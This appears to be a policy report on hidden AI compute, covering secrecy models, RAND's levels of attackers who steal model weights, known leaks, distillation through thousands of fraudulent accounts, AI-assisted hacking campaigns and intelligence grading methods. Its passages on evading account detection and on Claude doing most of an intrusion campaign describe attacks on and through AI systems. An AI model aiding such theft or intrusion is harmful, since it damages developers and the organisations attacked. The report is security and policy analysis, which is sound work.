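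States run some of the mining that continues under a ban. Venezuela reaffirmed its ban on mining in May 2026, yet Philpot estimates that mining there grew by about 20% between March and June. He quotes an expert who says that the state runs most of the mining there, while the police pursue private miners who draw power from the residential grid.

AI would be harder to hide this way. Mining machines work independently, so an operator can unplug a hundred of them, load them onto a lorry and start again elsewhere. Someone running finished AI models on separate servers could do the same, but someone training a large model could not. Chinese companies also make most of the world's mining machines, so miners there don't have to smuggle them in.

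### A model of how secrets leak

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group of people could keep a secret. He wanted to show that large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon have come out. His model assumes that each person has the same small chance, p, of giving the secret away in any year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that all N people keep quiet for a year is then (1 − p)^N, and the rest of the formula follows from treating leaks as random events:

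chance of exposure within t years = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals. The lowest value, 4.09×10^-6 per person per year, comes from PRISM, the internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Grimes assumed that 30,000 people had kept the secret for six years and that it had a 50% chance of coming out within that time. The highest value, 2.45×10^-4, comes from a scandal over faulty forensic tests at the FBI, which he assumed had involved 500 people, also for six years.

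With the lowest p, a group of 1,000 has a chance of about 0.41% of a leak each year. Over ten years, t × (1 − (1 − p)^N) comes to 0.041, and the chance of exposure is 4%. For 10,000 people the same quantity is 0.40, and the chance is 33%. The highest p gives very different answers:

| People keeping the secret for ten years | Lowest p | Highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 89% |
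| 10,000 | 33% | over 99.9% |

A hidden data centre with 10,000 chips might need a few hundred people who know its purpose. With that many insiders, the model's estimate of the chance of a leak within ten years ranges from 1% to 51%, which is too wide to be much use in planning inspections. The model is more useful for showing why the number of insiders matters. For small groups, the risk depends almost entirely on the number of people multiplied by the number of years, so a project that halves its staff can last about twice as long at the same risk.

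Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, criticises Grimes for relying on only three cases and for guessing how many people were involved. Grimes's figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the entire staff of the National Security Agency, most of whom had probably never heard of the programme. If only 300 people knew, p would be 100 times higher, and a group of 1,000 would have a 97% chance of exposure within ten years instead of 4%. Grimes chose the large number to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt, so his lowest p is closer to a best case for secrecy than to a typical value.

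Robbins also found a calculus error that affects groups whose size changes over time. Grimes acknowledged it in a *Correction* (2016). The error doesn't affect the formula for a group of constant size, but that formula wrongly caps the expected number of leaks at one a year. The chance of exposure in the first year therefore can't exceed 63%, even if everyone on Earth knows the secret. The cap hardly affects results for groups of 10,000 or fewer at the lowest p.

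A more serious weakness is that everyone in the model is equally likely to talk, every year and in every country. Soviet biologists could not easily call a foreign newspaper or leave the country. If 30,000 of them knew the truth for 17 years, the lowest p gives an 86% chance that the secret would have come out sooner. The secret may have lasted by luck, many of the programme's staff may not have known its real purpose, or p may have been lower in a police state. The model also leaves out sudden changes in risk. Pasechnik defected on a trip to France, as Soviet controls were weakening, and Iraq's secret came out because Iraq lost a war.

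The model also leaves out discovery by outsiders, which could easily be the larger risk for a small project. If satellites, spies and customs officers together added 0.05 to the yearly rate of exposure, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance that a group of 1,000 would be exposed over ten years would rise from 4% to 42%.

### Secrets that nobody has found

Every case in the table has ended or been exposed, because otherwise nobody could have listed it. This makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Suppose five of ten secret projects were exposed after eight years and the other five are still hidden after thirty. A historian who could study only the first five would conclude that secrets last eight years, although the average for all ten is at least 19.

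Crypto AG shows how much one missing case can matter. A historian writing in 2019 could have mentioned suspicions about the company but could not have given the dates of its secret ownership. The longest state secret in the table would then have lasted 17 years, about as long as Khan's exports. Grimes admits that his estimates of p have the same problem, because they come only from conspiracies that failed. He thinks his other assumptions more than make up for this, but he has no data on successful conspiracies to check it against.

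Secret private operations can also be missing from the record. A smuggler who retires rich, or a miner who sells his machines and goes home, leaves no court records or archive. Governments, by contrast, keep files, and some eventually open them. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and told the world in 1993. Other countries had long suspected a weapons programme, but without the announcement they might never have learned how many bombs there were. It is therefore unclear whether the missing cases would favour states or private groups.

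Dates of public exposure can also overstate how long a secret lasted, because rival governments may have discovered it long before. Western agencies watched Khan's network for years before they acted, and American intelligence probably knew about Natanz before the exiles named it. An agency that finds a hidden site often keeps quiet so that it can continue watching or protect its sources.

The lack of a confirmed hidden AI project is weak evidence that there isn't one. Half of the secrets in the table lasted 16 years or more, while anyone hiding a cluster of H100s could not have started before 2022. According to Grimes's formula, a secret shared by 1,000 people has a 2% to 58% chance of coming out within four years.

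## Theft and copying of AI models

Someone who steals a model's weights needs secrecy only until a copy has left the owner's network, whereas a hidden cluster of chips has to stay hidden for as long as it runs. The owner can't get the copy back, so the thief can use it for years. How far a stolen model replaces stolen chips depends on how many copies the thief wants to run and how soon they need a newer version.

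### What a stolen model saves

Stealing a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would save the thief as much compute as 1,000 diverted H100s could supply in three years. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led RAND's research on weight theft, says that stealing a model such as GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra would save hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Training costs have risen since then.

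To run the model, the thief needs only enough chips to hold its 810 gigabytes in memory. Two servers with a total of 16 H100s would be enough. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8×10^11 FLOP. If each chip managed 10^14 FLOP per second, a quarter of its useful speed in training, the two servers would produce about 2,000 tokens a second, enough to serve around 100 people at once. At that speed, the servers would need about 750 years to do as much computing as Meta did in training.

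A criminal group that wants one capable model for fraud or hacking can steal it and do without nearly all the chips it would otherwise have needed. Theft is much less useful to a government that wants a million copies working on research or surveillance, because running those copies takes a large data centre even if the weights are stolen.

The thief also gets only one version of the model, and developers release better ones every few months. He can adapt the stolen model with his own data, but to keep up with the frontier he has to steal again or train a successor himself. An intelligence agency with lasting access to a developer's network might copy each new model as it appeared, while an employee who walks out with a disk can probably steal only once.

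### RAND's scale of attackers

The standard assessment of who could steal weights is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the interview study by Nevo and his colleagues. It scores its 38 attack methods at each of five levels of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5). The methods fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- using stolen credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
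- bypassing that system
- attacks specific to AI
- reaching protected data or networks
- physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human agents

The last two columns of the table count the methods that the scores rate as likely or very unlikely to succeed.

| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget up to | Methods with at least a 60% chance | Methods with at most a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
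| OC1 | hobbyist | one person, several days | $1,000 | 0 | 28 |
| OC2 | lone professional hacker | one person, several weeks | $10,000 | 2 | 23 |
| OC3 | criminal syndicate or insider | ten people, several months | $1 million | 13 | 9 |
| OC4 | state-sponsored group | 100 people, one year | $10 million | 18 | 1 |
| OC5 | a leading state's top priority | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | 29 | 0 |

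The levels describe operations rather than organisations. According to RAND, a leading state can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. The number of promising methods rises only from 13 for a criminal syndicate to 18 for a routine state operation. The gap is much larger between a syndicate and the few operations on which a leading state spends most.

These scores are expert judgements. RAND calls them a "center of mass" of opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods. The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with ordinary security, and they counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker one step closer to the weights. A complete theft usually takes several steps, so small differences in the scores can become large differences in the chance of stealing the weights. If a theft took three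 independent steps, an attacker with a 70% chance at each would succeed about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), while one with a 90% chance at each would succeed about 73% of the time.

States can also better sustain repeated attempts. Suppose a developer's defences gave each attempted theft only a 5% chance of success. A state agency that made ten independent attempts a year would have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the first year and a 92% chance within five years. A criminal group could also try ten times, but it would probably have to pay for at least nine failures and would risk arrest each time.

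### Stealing know-how

Besides weights, AI companies have valuable techniques for building better models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend the framework to these techniques. They consulted 20 experts and list 44 attack methods, six of them new. A company can keep weights, which are a large file, on a few guarded servers, but an important technique may fit into a few sentences, and many employees need to know it. The experts were most worried about people, including former employees and staff who talk too freely at conferences. They thought even amateurs could use several of the methods, mainly because these exploit a company's carelessness.

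Stolen know-how makes chips more valuable instead of replacing them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, almost a threefold gain each year. An actor who stole a year's worth of improvements could do with 1,000 H100s what had previously taken nearly 3,000, and could use the same improvements in later models. An actor without chips or engineers would gain nothing directly but could sell the information to someone who had them. Stolen know-how therefore benefits governments and large companies more than criminal groups, even if an individual with few resources steals it.

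Outsiders know little about how well developers protect either asset in 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most leading developers may already take the measures needed against amateurs and lone hackers, and could start preparing now for criminal syndicates and insiders. Protection against states would require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and companies might need government help to achieve it. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but it explicitly did not promise to stop a state that targeted it specifically. Nobody outside the companies can easily check such claims. RAND researchers who studied the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries concluded that security standards depend on verification and enforcement.

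### Known leaks and thefts

Several leaks and thefts are publicly known, but there seems to be no confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. Individuals were responsible for most of the known incidents.

| Case | What the person or group obtained | Actor | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | weights | unidentified individual | the weights are public |
| OpenAI, 2023 | staff discussions of AI designs | a private hacker, in OpenAI's view | press report |
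| Mistral, 2024 | weights of an older model | a customer's employee | Mistral confirmed it |
| Google, 2022–23 | files on AI chips and data centres | insider, to benefit himself and China | conviction |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | use of an unreleased model | small private group | press report |
| Distillation, 2024–26 | models' answers | Chinese companies | accusations |

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an overenthusiastic employee of a customer. Neither leak required hacking. People can still download copies, although both models are now so outdated that few would want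 them.

According to the New York Times, the hacker in the OpenAI case got into the company's internal messaging system but not the systems where it builds its models. OpenAI didn't tell the public at the time, partly because it believed he had no ties to a foreign government.

The most serious theft that prosecutors have proved in court was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. From May 2022 to April 2023, he copied more than 1,000 files from the company's network to a personal account. The files described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, and the hardware and software that make thousands of chips work together. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, telling investors that he could build an AI supercomputer based on Google's technology. Google first questioned him about uploads in December 2023, about 19 months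 after he started copying files.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty of seven counts each of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Prosecutors showed that he had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and wanted to help state-controlled organisations, but not that an official had told him to steal anything. He was therefore an insider who hoped to profit from serving a state, and he counts as a non-state actor unless evidence of orders emerges. The secrets he stole were also useful only to someone with a great many chips.

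Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a small group of private users had gained access through an outside vendor to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then offering only to selected organisations. Anthropic said it was investigating. The group could use the model but never held its weights, so Anthropic could cut off the group's access at any time.

### Distillation by Chinese companies

Distillation is the only form of model copying with a public record of large, continuing operations, and private companies allegedly run them. A company collects a stronger model's answers that show a skill its own model lacks, such as writing software, and trains its model on them. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts, and train on the grades.

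Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

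According to Lawfare, Anthropic told American lawmakers that people affiliated with Alibaba had later run a larger campaign, holding 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That averages 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account each day, no more than a busy programmer might make. To notice the campaign, Anthropic had to recognise that thousands of apparently separate customers were acting together.

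These campaigns also avoid the main disadvantage of stealing weights, which is that the stolen model becomes outdated. Distillers can query each new model on the day of its release, as long as they can keep opening accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

Distillation still doesn't replace chips. Anthropic doesn't say how long the exchanges were, but if they averaged 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's came to about 58 billion tokens. Training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on that many tokens, at about six operations per parameter per token, would take 1.4×10^23 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could do in four days. But Meta trained the original model on 15.6 trillion tokens, about 270 times as many. A company that has only the answers still needs a good base model to train on them, either its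 own or one that somebody else has published.

DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million to train one of its models, but American agencies dispute the figure because it omits the cost of distilled data, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). DeepSeek had already said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it had spent well over $500 million on hardware. DeepSeek may have saved a good deal by copying, but it also had compute of its own.

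Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because a company needs advanced chips to distill at scale. This is partly right, since training and testing the copying model takes chips. But if a company can reach a given level with fewer chips by copying, each smuggled or rented chip is worth more to it, and controls have to be stricter to have the same effect. Although China has far less compute than the United States, its models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. Distillation may partly explain why the gap is so small. Better algorithms and smuggled or rented chips could explain the rest, and nobody has publicly separated their effects.

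### The government's response and the companies' replies

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American companies' models since at least late 2024. If the agencies are right, some of this activity had lasted almost two years, longer than Storm-2139 or most known chip smugglers operated. The agencies advised American developers to check customers' identities more carefully. They also suggested that a developer who suspects distillation could quietly switch the customer to a weaker model or make the answers less useful for training.

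The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The public figures aren't enough to confirm this. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that those figures don't measure how much China's AI industry as a whole depends on distillation.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed reported them. China's government rejected similar accusations in July as American "hegemonism", and no court has ruled on them, according to Benin Web TV (2026). Anthropic is also an interested party. It competes with these companies and has long supported restrictions on chip exports, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) points out. But OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in 2025, and Anthropic says it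 traced some accounts to particular researchers and that other companies saw the same activity on their systems.

The agencies claim only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which would make the companies state-tolerated actors at most. The companies had strong commercial reasons to copy American models, and they could apparently do so for a long time without any of the powers that only a government has. Their government's tolerance did protect them in one way, because an American developer can close accounts but can't easily use the courts to stop a company in Beijing or Shanghai.

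### Models that nobody needs to steal

Many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The best of these open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's measure, which combines the results of many tests. A criminal willing to wait that long can therefore download a model roughly as capable as the one he might have stolen.

This greatly reduces the value of a single theft. If the lag stays at four months, a thief has to steal about three models a year to stay ahead of what everyone can get for free. Few private groups could do that, and few would have a reason to. States are better at repeated break-ins, but this gives them a lead of only months.

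Running an open-weight model still requires hardware. At $3 per hour for each chip, renting 16 H100s for a year would cost about $420,000. A criminal syndicate at RAND's third level, with a budget of up to $1 million, could afford this, but a lone hacker with $10,000 could pay for about nine days. The hacker would have to use a smaller model, rent for a few hours at a time or buy stolen access. Criminals outside the countries under American restrictions could usually rent the chips legally, so they wouldn't have to divert any compute.

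The four-month figure is an average over many abilities, and the lag may be longer in those that matter most to an attacker. Models trained on another model's answers can do well on common tests but worse on unfamiliar work. Several of the companies accused of distillation publish their models' weights, so criminals may already benefit from what those companies copied, without the safeguards that the American developers built in. If these companies kept their best models private, or if American developers stopped the copying, the lag could grow and theft would become worthwhile again.

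### AI as a help to attackers

AI may also let small groups attempt break-ins that used to require a large team. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2025 that these models could complete half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In April 2026, AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.

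AISI's simulated network had no defenders who could detect and remove an intruder, so the result doesn't show that the model could steal from a well-protected AI company. It does suggest that a small group with such a model could do the routine work of a much larger group.

Criminals and states already use AI for cyberattacks. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it described a campaign against about 30 targets by a group it believed was working for the Chinese state. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded, although its results sometimes included passwords that didn't work. Neither report mentions stolen model weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations the company disrupted between December 2025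 and August 2026. A developer can report only the attackers it catches using its own models, so such reports can't show whether states or criminals have gained more.

RAND's scores give a rough idea of how much a criminal group could do with skill alone. A leading state's top-priority operation reaches the 60% mark with 16 attack methods that a criminal syndicate does not. By a rough division, six of these mainly involve breaking into software and accounts, where AI could help a great deal. Seven need human agents or physical access, and three need some of both. A syndicate whose AI gave it a state's hacking skill would still lack spies to place in the company and a police force willing to ignore the theft.

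### Why states may gain as much

States can use open-weight models and AI hackers too, and they have more compute to run them on. AISI found that models got further in its simulated attack when allowed to process more tokens. If that holds for real targets, a government with 10,000 chips could run many more attempts, and longer ones, than a gang with 16. Its experts could also check the model's work and take over where it got stuck, whereas an unskilled criminal might not notice that the model had made up a password.

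A government may also have better models. Developers have begun to withhold their most capable hacking models from the public, and they are more likely to share these with their own government's agencies than with anyone else. Governments may also have legal means of demanding access. Private groups would then be using open-weight models several months old against defenders with the newest ones. Companies that use AI to find and fix their own security weaknesses will probably shut out the least skilled attackers first, so states could become the only attackers able to steal weights, even if AI makes every attacker more capable.

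Private groups have the advantage of needing less. A gang that wants to write convincing fraud messages may find this year's open-weight model good enough for a long time, and a company that wants to sell a competitive chatbot can distil a stronger model. Neither has to break into an AI company. A state that wants to know what an unreleased model can do, or to run it without the developer watching, has no such substitute. It would also have good reason to keep a successful theft quiet, and because copying weights leaves the original in place, the developer might never learn of it.

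## How analysts grade actors, sources and claims

Nobody reports a theft that goes unnoticed, and most reports of diverted compute come from people who benefit from being believed. Intelligence analysts have long had the same problem with missiles and spies. Since the Second World War, they have developed methods for judging what an actor might do, how far to trust a source and how confident to be in a conclusion. These methods help, but researchers who tested them have found serious weaknesses.

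### Capability, intent and opportunity

An actor has the capability to do something if it has the skill, money and equipment. It has the intent if it wants to, and the opportunity if circumstances allow it. A threat requires all three, so analysts judge each one separately. Otherwise they can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

Alan Hsu, the owner of a Houston company that smuggled Nvidia chips, pleaded guilty. After the plea became public, the local US attorney told reporters that such chips could help design weapons and operate drones, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). That statement describes what the chips can do, but prosecutors did not speculate about what the buyers were doing with them or whether a foreign government was involved.

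In *AI chip smuggling into China*, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, make separate estimates for different smuggling methods, and only then ask whether buyers linked to China will aim for large-scale smuggling.

The table applies the three tests to one task, running 10,000 diverted H100e for two years.

| Actor | Capability | Intent | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
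| US agencies | high | low today, because few rules limit their compute | high |
| Chinese agencies | high | plausible, but no order is public | high at home |
| North Korean agencies | high for theft, doubtful for running a cluster | strong motive | low, with few sellers and unreliable electricity |
| Smuggling networks | shown for moving chips, not for running them | profit | good where officials rarely check |
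| Criminal hijackers | low at this scale | low, because they mostly want money | many exposed machines, each for a short time |

Intent is the hardest of the three to judge and can change fastest. A treaty that limited training would give American agencies a motive for diversion that they lack today, while their capability would stay the same.

### Grading the source apart from the report

An analyst using the Admiralty code gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. British naval intelligence devised the code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. SANS, a company that trains computer-security staff, recommends it for reports about cyberattacks.

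| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability unknown | 6: truth unknown |

Analysts use a letter to grade the source's past record and a number to grade how well the report agrees with other information. An A5 report comes from an excellent source but contradicts what analysts already know. If independent sources confirm a report from a known liar, analysts grade it E1. A new source has no record, so it gets an F however convincing it sounds.

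An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in lorries. The Germans passed on about 100 reports, and American analysts relied heavily on them before the 2003 invasion, although they couldn't question him themselves. His accounts seemed credible because they were detailed and technically plausible, but he had no record to justify trusting him. In 2011 he admitted that he had made the story up.

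In practice, analysts struggle to assign the letter and the number independently. A study of army intelligence reports from 1968 found that most codes paired a letter with the number of the same rank (A1, B2, C3 and so on), which suggests that people decide whether they trust the source and then grade the content to match. In 1975 the psychologist Michael Samet had American army captains interpret the same codes in two tasks, and in about a third of cases their answers to the two tasks didn't clearly agree.

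In a more recent experiment with 74 Canadian and British analysts, only 62% knew the scales. On average, the analysts rated an E1 report as more likely to be accurate than an A5 report, but the A5 report as more trustworthy. An official who asks an analyst "Is this accurate?" may therefore get a different answer from one who asks "Can we trust this?" about the same report.

### Likelihood and confidence

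American and British analysts use standard terms for how likely something is, and each term stands for a range of probabilities. The American terms come from *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually known as ICD 203, from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. The British terms come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

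| American term | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | 1–5% | remote chance | up to 5% |
| very unlikely | 5–20% | highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| unlikely | 20–45% | unlikely | 25–35% |
| roughly even chance | 45–55% | realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| likely | 55–80% | likely or probable | 55–75% |
| very likely | 80–95% | highly likely | 80–90% |
| almost certain | 95–99% | almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

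The two scales are similar but not interchangeable. A 42% chance is "unlikely" in Washington and a "realistic possibility" in London.

Confidence is a judgement about how good the evidence is, separate from likelihood. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. She might also give an even chance that a country she knows little about has a secret data centre, but with low confidence, because one good photograph could change her mind. British analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their information, how rigorously they have examined it and how quickly the situation is changing. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* warns against the same confusion in its discussion of an American estimate on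 Iran's nuclear programme.

These scales can make a vague accusation more precise. In September 2026, American agencies wrote that Chinese companies had distilled American models "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they were following the ODNI scale, they put the chance that the government knew at 55% to 80%.

Most of the evidence about chip smuggling comes without stated probabilities or confidence levels. ICD 203, the American standard, excludes purely law-enforcement information, and prosecutors don't rate each sentence of an indictment this way. Many intelligence reports lack these ratings too. A practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments said in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used ICD 203.

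Standard words are of little use if readers understand them differently. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office of estimates, discovered this in 1951 after his staff wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When he asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Publishing a scale only partly solves the problem. In a 2014 study by David Budescu and his colleagues, people in 24 countries read sentences from climate assessments that use a similar scale. The readers took the words to mean odds closer to 50% than the scientists intended, and understood them better when each word appeared with a numerical range.

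Intelligence forecasts can be quite accurate. In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian strategic analysts against what later happened. The analysts distinguished well between events that would happen and events that wouldn't, and their main fault was excessive caution. But those forecasts concerned events that outsiders could later check. An analyst who gives a 30% chance that a country is hiding a large cluster may never learn whether it was, so she has little chance to improve, and others can't easily tell how good her judgement is.

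### Five kinds of claim

The table gives Admiralty grades to five common claims about diverted compute. The grades are rough, and another analyst could reasonably raise or lower any of them by one step.

| Claim | What the source gains if people believe it | Grade | What would corroborate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Indictment:* smugglers sent Supermicro servers worth $510 million to China | a conviction, and support for a larger budget | B2 | shipping and bank records that survive a trial |
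| *Manufacturer's denial:* Nvidia had no evidence of diversion in 2025 | sales, and looser export rules | C5 | an outside audit of its sales and repair records |
| *Think tank's simulation:* smugglers took about 660,000 H100e to China | attention, funding and influence on policy | B3 | customs data, or sellers' accounts |
| *Security vendor's report:* criminals resell stolen AI access | new customers | B2 | a rival vendor's own observations, or victims' bills |
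| *Laboratory's accusation:* Chinese companies copied Claude through false accounts | tighter rules for its competitors | C2 | an independent examiner with access to the account records |

American prosecutors can demand documents and mostly bring cases that they expect to win. In the 2022 fiscal year, fewer than 300 of about 72,000 federal defendants were acquitted at trial. But most defendants plead guilty, so a jury never tests the figures in their charges. Willy Sun's plea, for example, doesn't establish who finally received the Supermicro servers. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that they reached Alibaba, which denies it.

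Juries also sometimes accept only part of a case. In November 2026 a New York jury convicted Huawei on 10 counts, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets, but rejected racketeering, the most serious charge, according to Associated Press' *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei is Guilty of Conspiracy to Steal Trade Secrets* (2026). The case had been public since January 2019, as IBTimes UK's *Tech Giant Huawei Convicted of Conspiring to Steal Trade Secrets* notes. If the chip cases take as long, courts won't have tested some of the 2026 allegations until 2034, when the chips will be worthless.

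Official inspections are usually good corroboration, but smugglers prepare for them. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), the indictment accuses Sun of helping to stage dummy servers in December 2025 and of lying to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect the servers. An inspector fooled by the dummies would have honestly but wrongly reported that all the servers were present.

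Nvidia knows more than anyone about its direct sales, and has a strong interest in what people believe about the rest of the trade in its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to say he had seen no evidence of smuggling. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* reports that the company has softened its tone as prosecutors have brought cases, and that Taiwanese prosecutors call one of its managers the "core figure" in a smuggling group. The prosecutors have not accused Nvidia itself. The Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Nvidia described enforcement as "rigorous and effective" after the Supermicro charges.

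Nvidia's denials are also hard to reconcile with its description of its own checks. Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that a company spokesman claimed its system tracks all GPU transactions, even second-hand ones. Nvidia should then have noticed thousands of chips going to the wrong buyers, unless the tracking has large gaps, in which case its failure to see smuggling was weak evidence that there was none.

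Simulations need to be graded differently because their results depend partly on information about the world and partly on the analysts' assumptions. PHIA, the British government's office for standards in intelligence assessment, wants analysts to distinguish judgements that rely on information from those that rely only on assumptions. In Epoch AI's model, the list of alleged cases is information, but the detection rate is mostly assumption. The B3 in the table is therefore roughly an average, since the list alone would deserve a better grade than the total.

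Customs data offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The two governments collected these figures separately, and neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate smuggling. At the price Greg Lui's firm allegedly paid, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 90,000 H100s. But importers often record where goods were made, while exporters record their next destination, so servers that passed through Hong Kong could account for some of the gap. The figures also don't show which chips the servers contained.

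Several sources are better than one only if their information is independent. CNAS (2025) quotes a Chinese start-up founder who thought there were more than 100,000 H100s in China in 2024, which is close to CNAS's own figure from sellers' online listings. The founder may have relied on the same sellers' boasts, so the two figures may not corroborate each other. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told a congressional committee that industry sources had described large-scale H100 smuggling by early 2024, but readers can't grade those sources because they are unnamed. His testimony is stronger where he cites journalists at The Information, who interviewed people in eight separate smuggling networks and saw evidence of their deals.

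The same doubt applies to accusations of distillation. Anthropic can see its own account records, so it can detect millions of suspicious requests more easily than it can identify who ordered them. American agencies later supported the accusation, but if they mainly used records from Anthropic and its competitors, their statement adds less than it appears to. Security vendors' reports have a similar limit because each vendor observes mostly its own customers and decoys. Two vendors corroborate each other when they describe the same attack from different machines, but ten news articles about one vendor's report don't corroborate it.

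### What finding nothing proves

If investigators search for a secret project and find nothing, it becomes less likely that the project exists. How much less depends on how good the search was:

chance after finding nothing = p × (1 − d) ÷ (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

Here p is the chance, before the search, that the project exists, and d is the chance that the search would find the project if it exists.

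Suppose, as an invented example, that a state has a 20% chance of having a secret AI project, and that a search would find such a project 70% of the time. Among 100 such states, 20 would have a project, and the search would miss six of those projects. It would also find nothing in the 80 states without one. Six of the 86 states with no finding would therefore have a project, so a search that finds nothing lowers the chance from 20% to about 7%. If the search would find only 30% of projects, it would miss 14 of the 20, and the chance would fall only to about 15% (14 out of 94).

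If two independent searches each have a 70% chance of detecting a site and both find nothing, an initial 20% probability that the site exists falls to about 2%. Satellites often miss small sites, so a satellite search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence against a site of 1,000 H100e than against an undisguised site of 100,000 H100e.

By the same formula, finding nothing can never make a project more likely. Supporters of invading Iraq drew the opposite conclusion. United Nations inspectors returned there in November 2002, soon after American intelligence had stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had active weapons programmes. They made some 700 inspections and found no such programmes, which supporters of an invasion took as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding them. Good hiding lowers d, so the estimate should have fallen only slightly, but it should not have stayed the same or risen.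 After the invasion, investigators established that Iraq had no stocks of these weapons and had abandoned most of the work in the 1990s.

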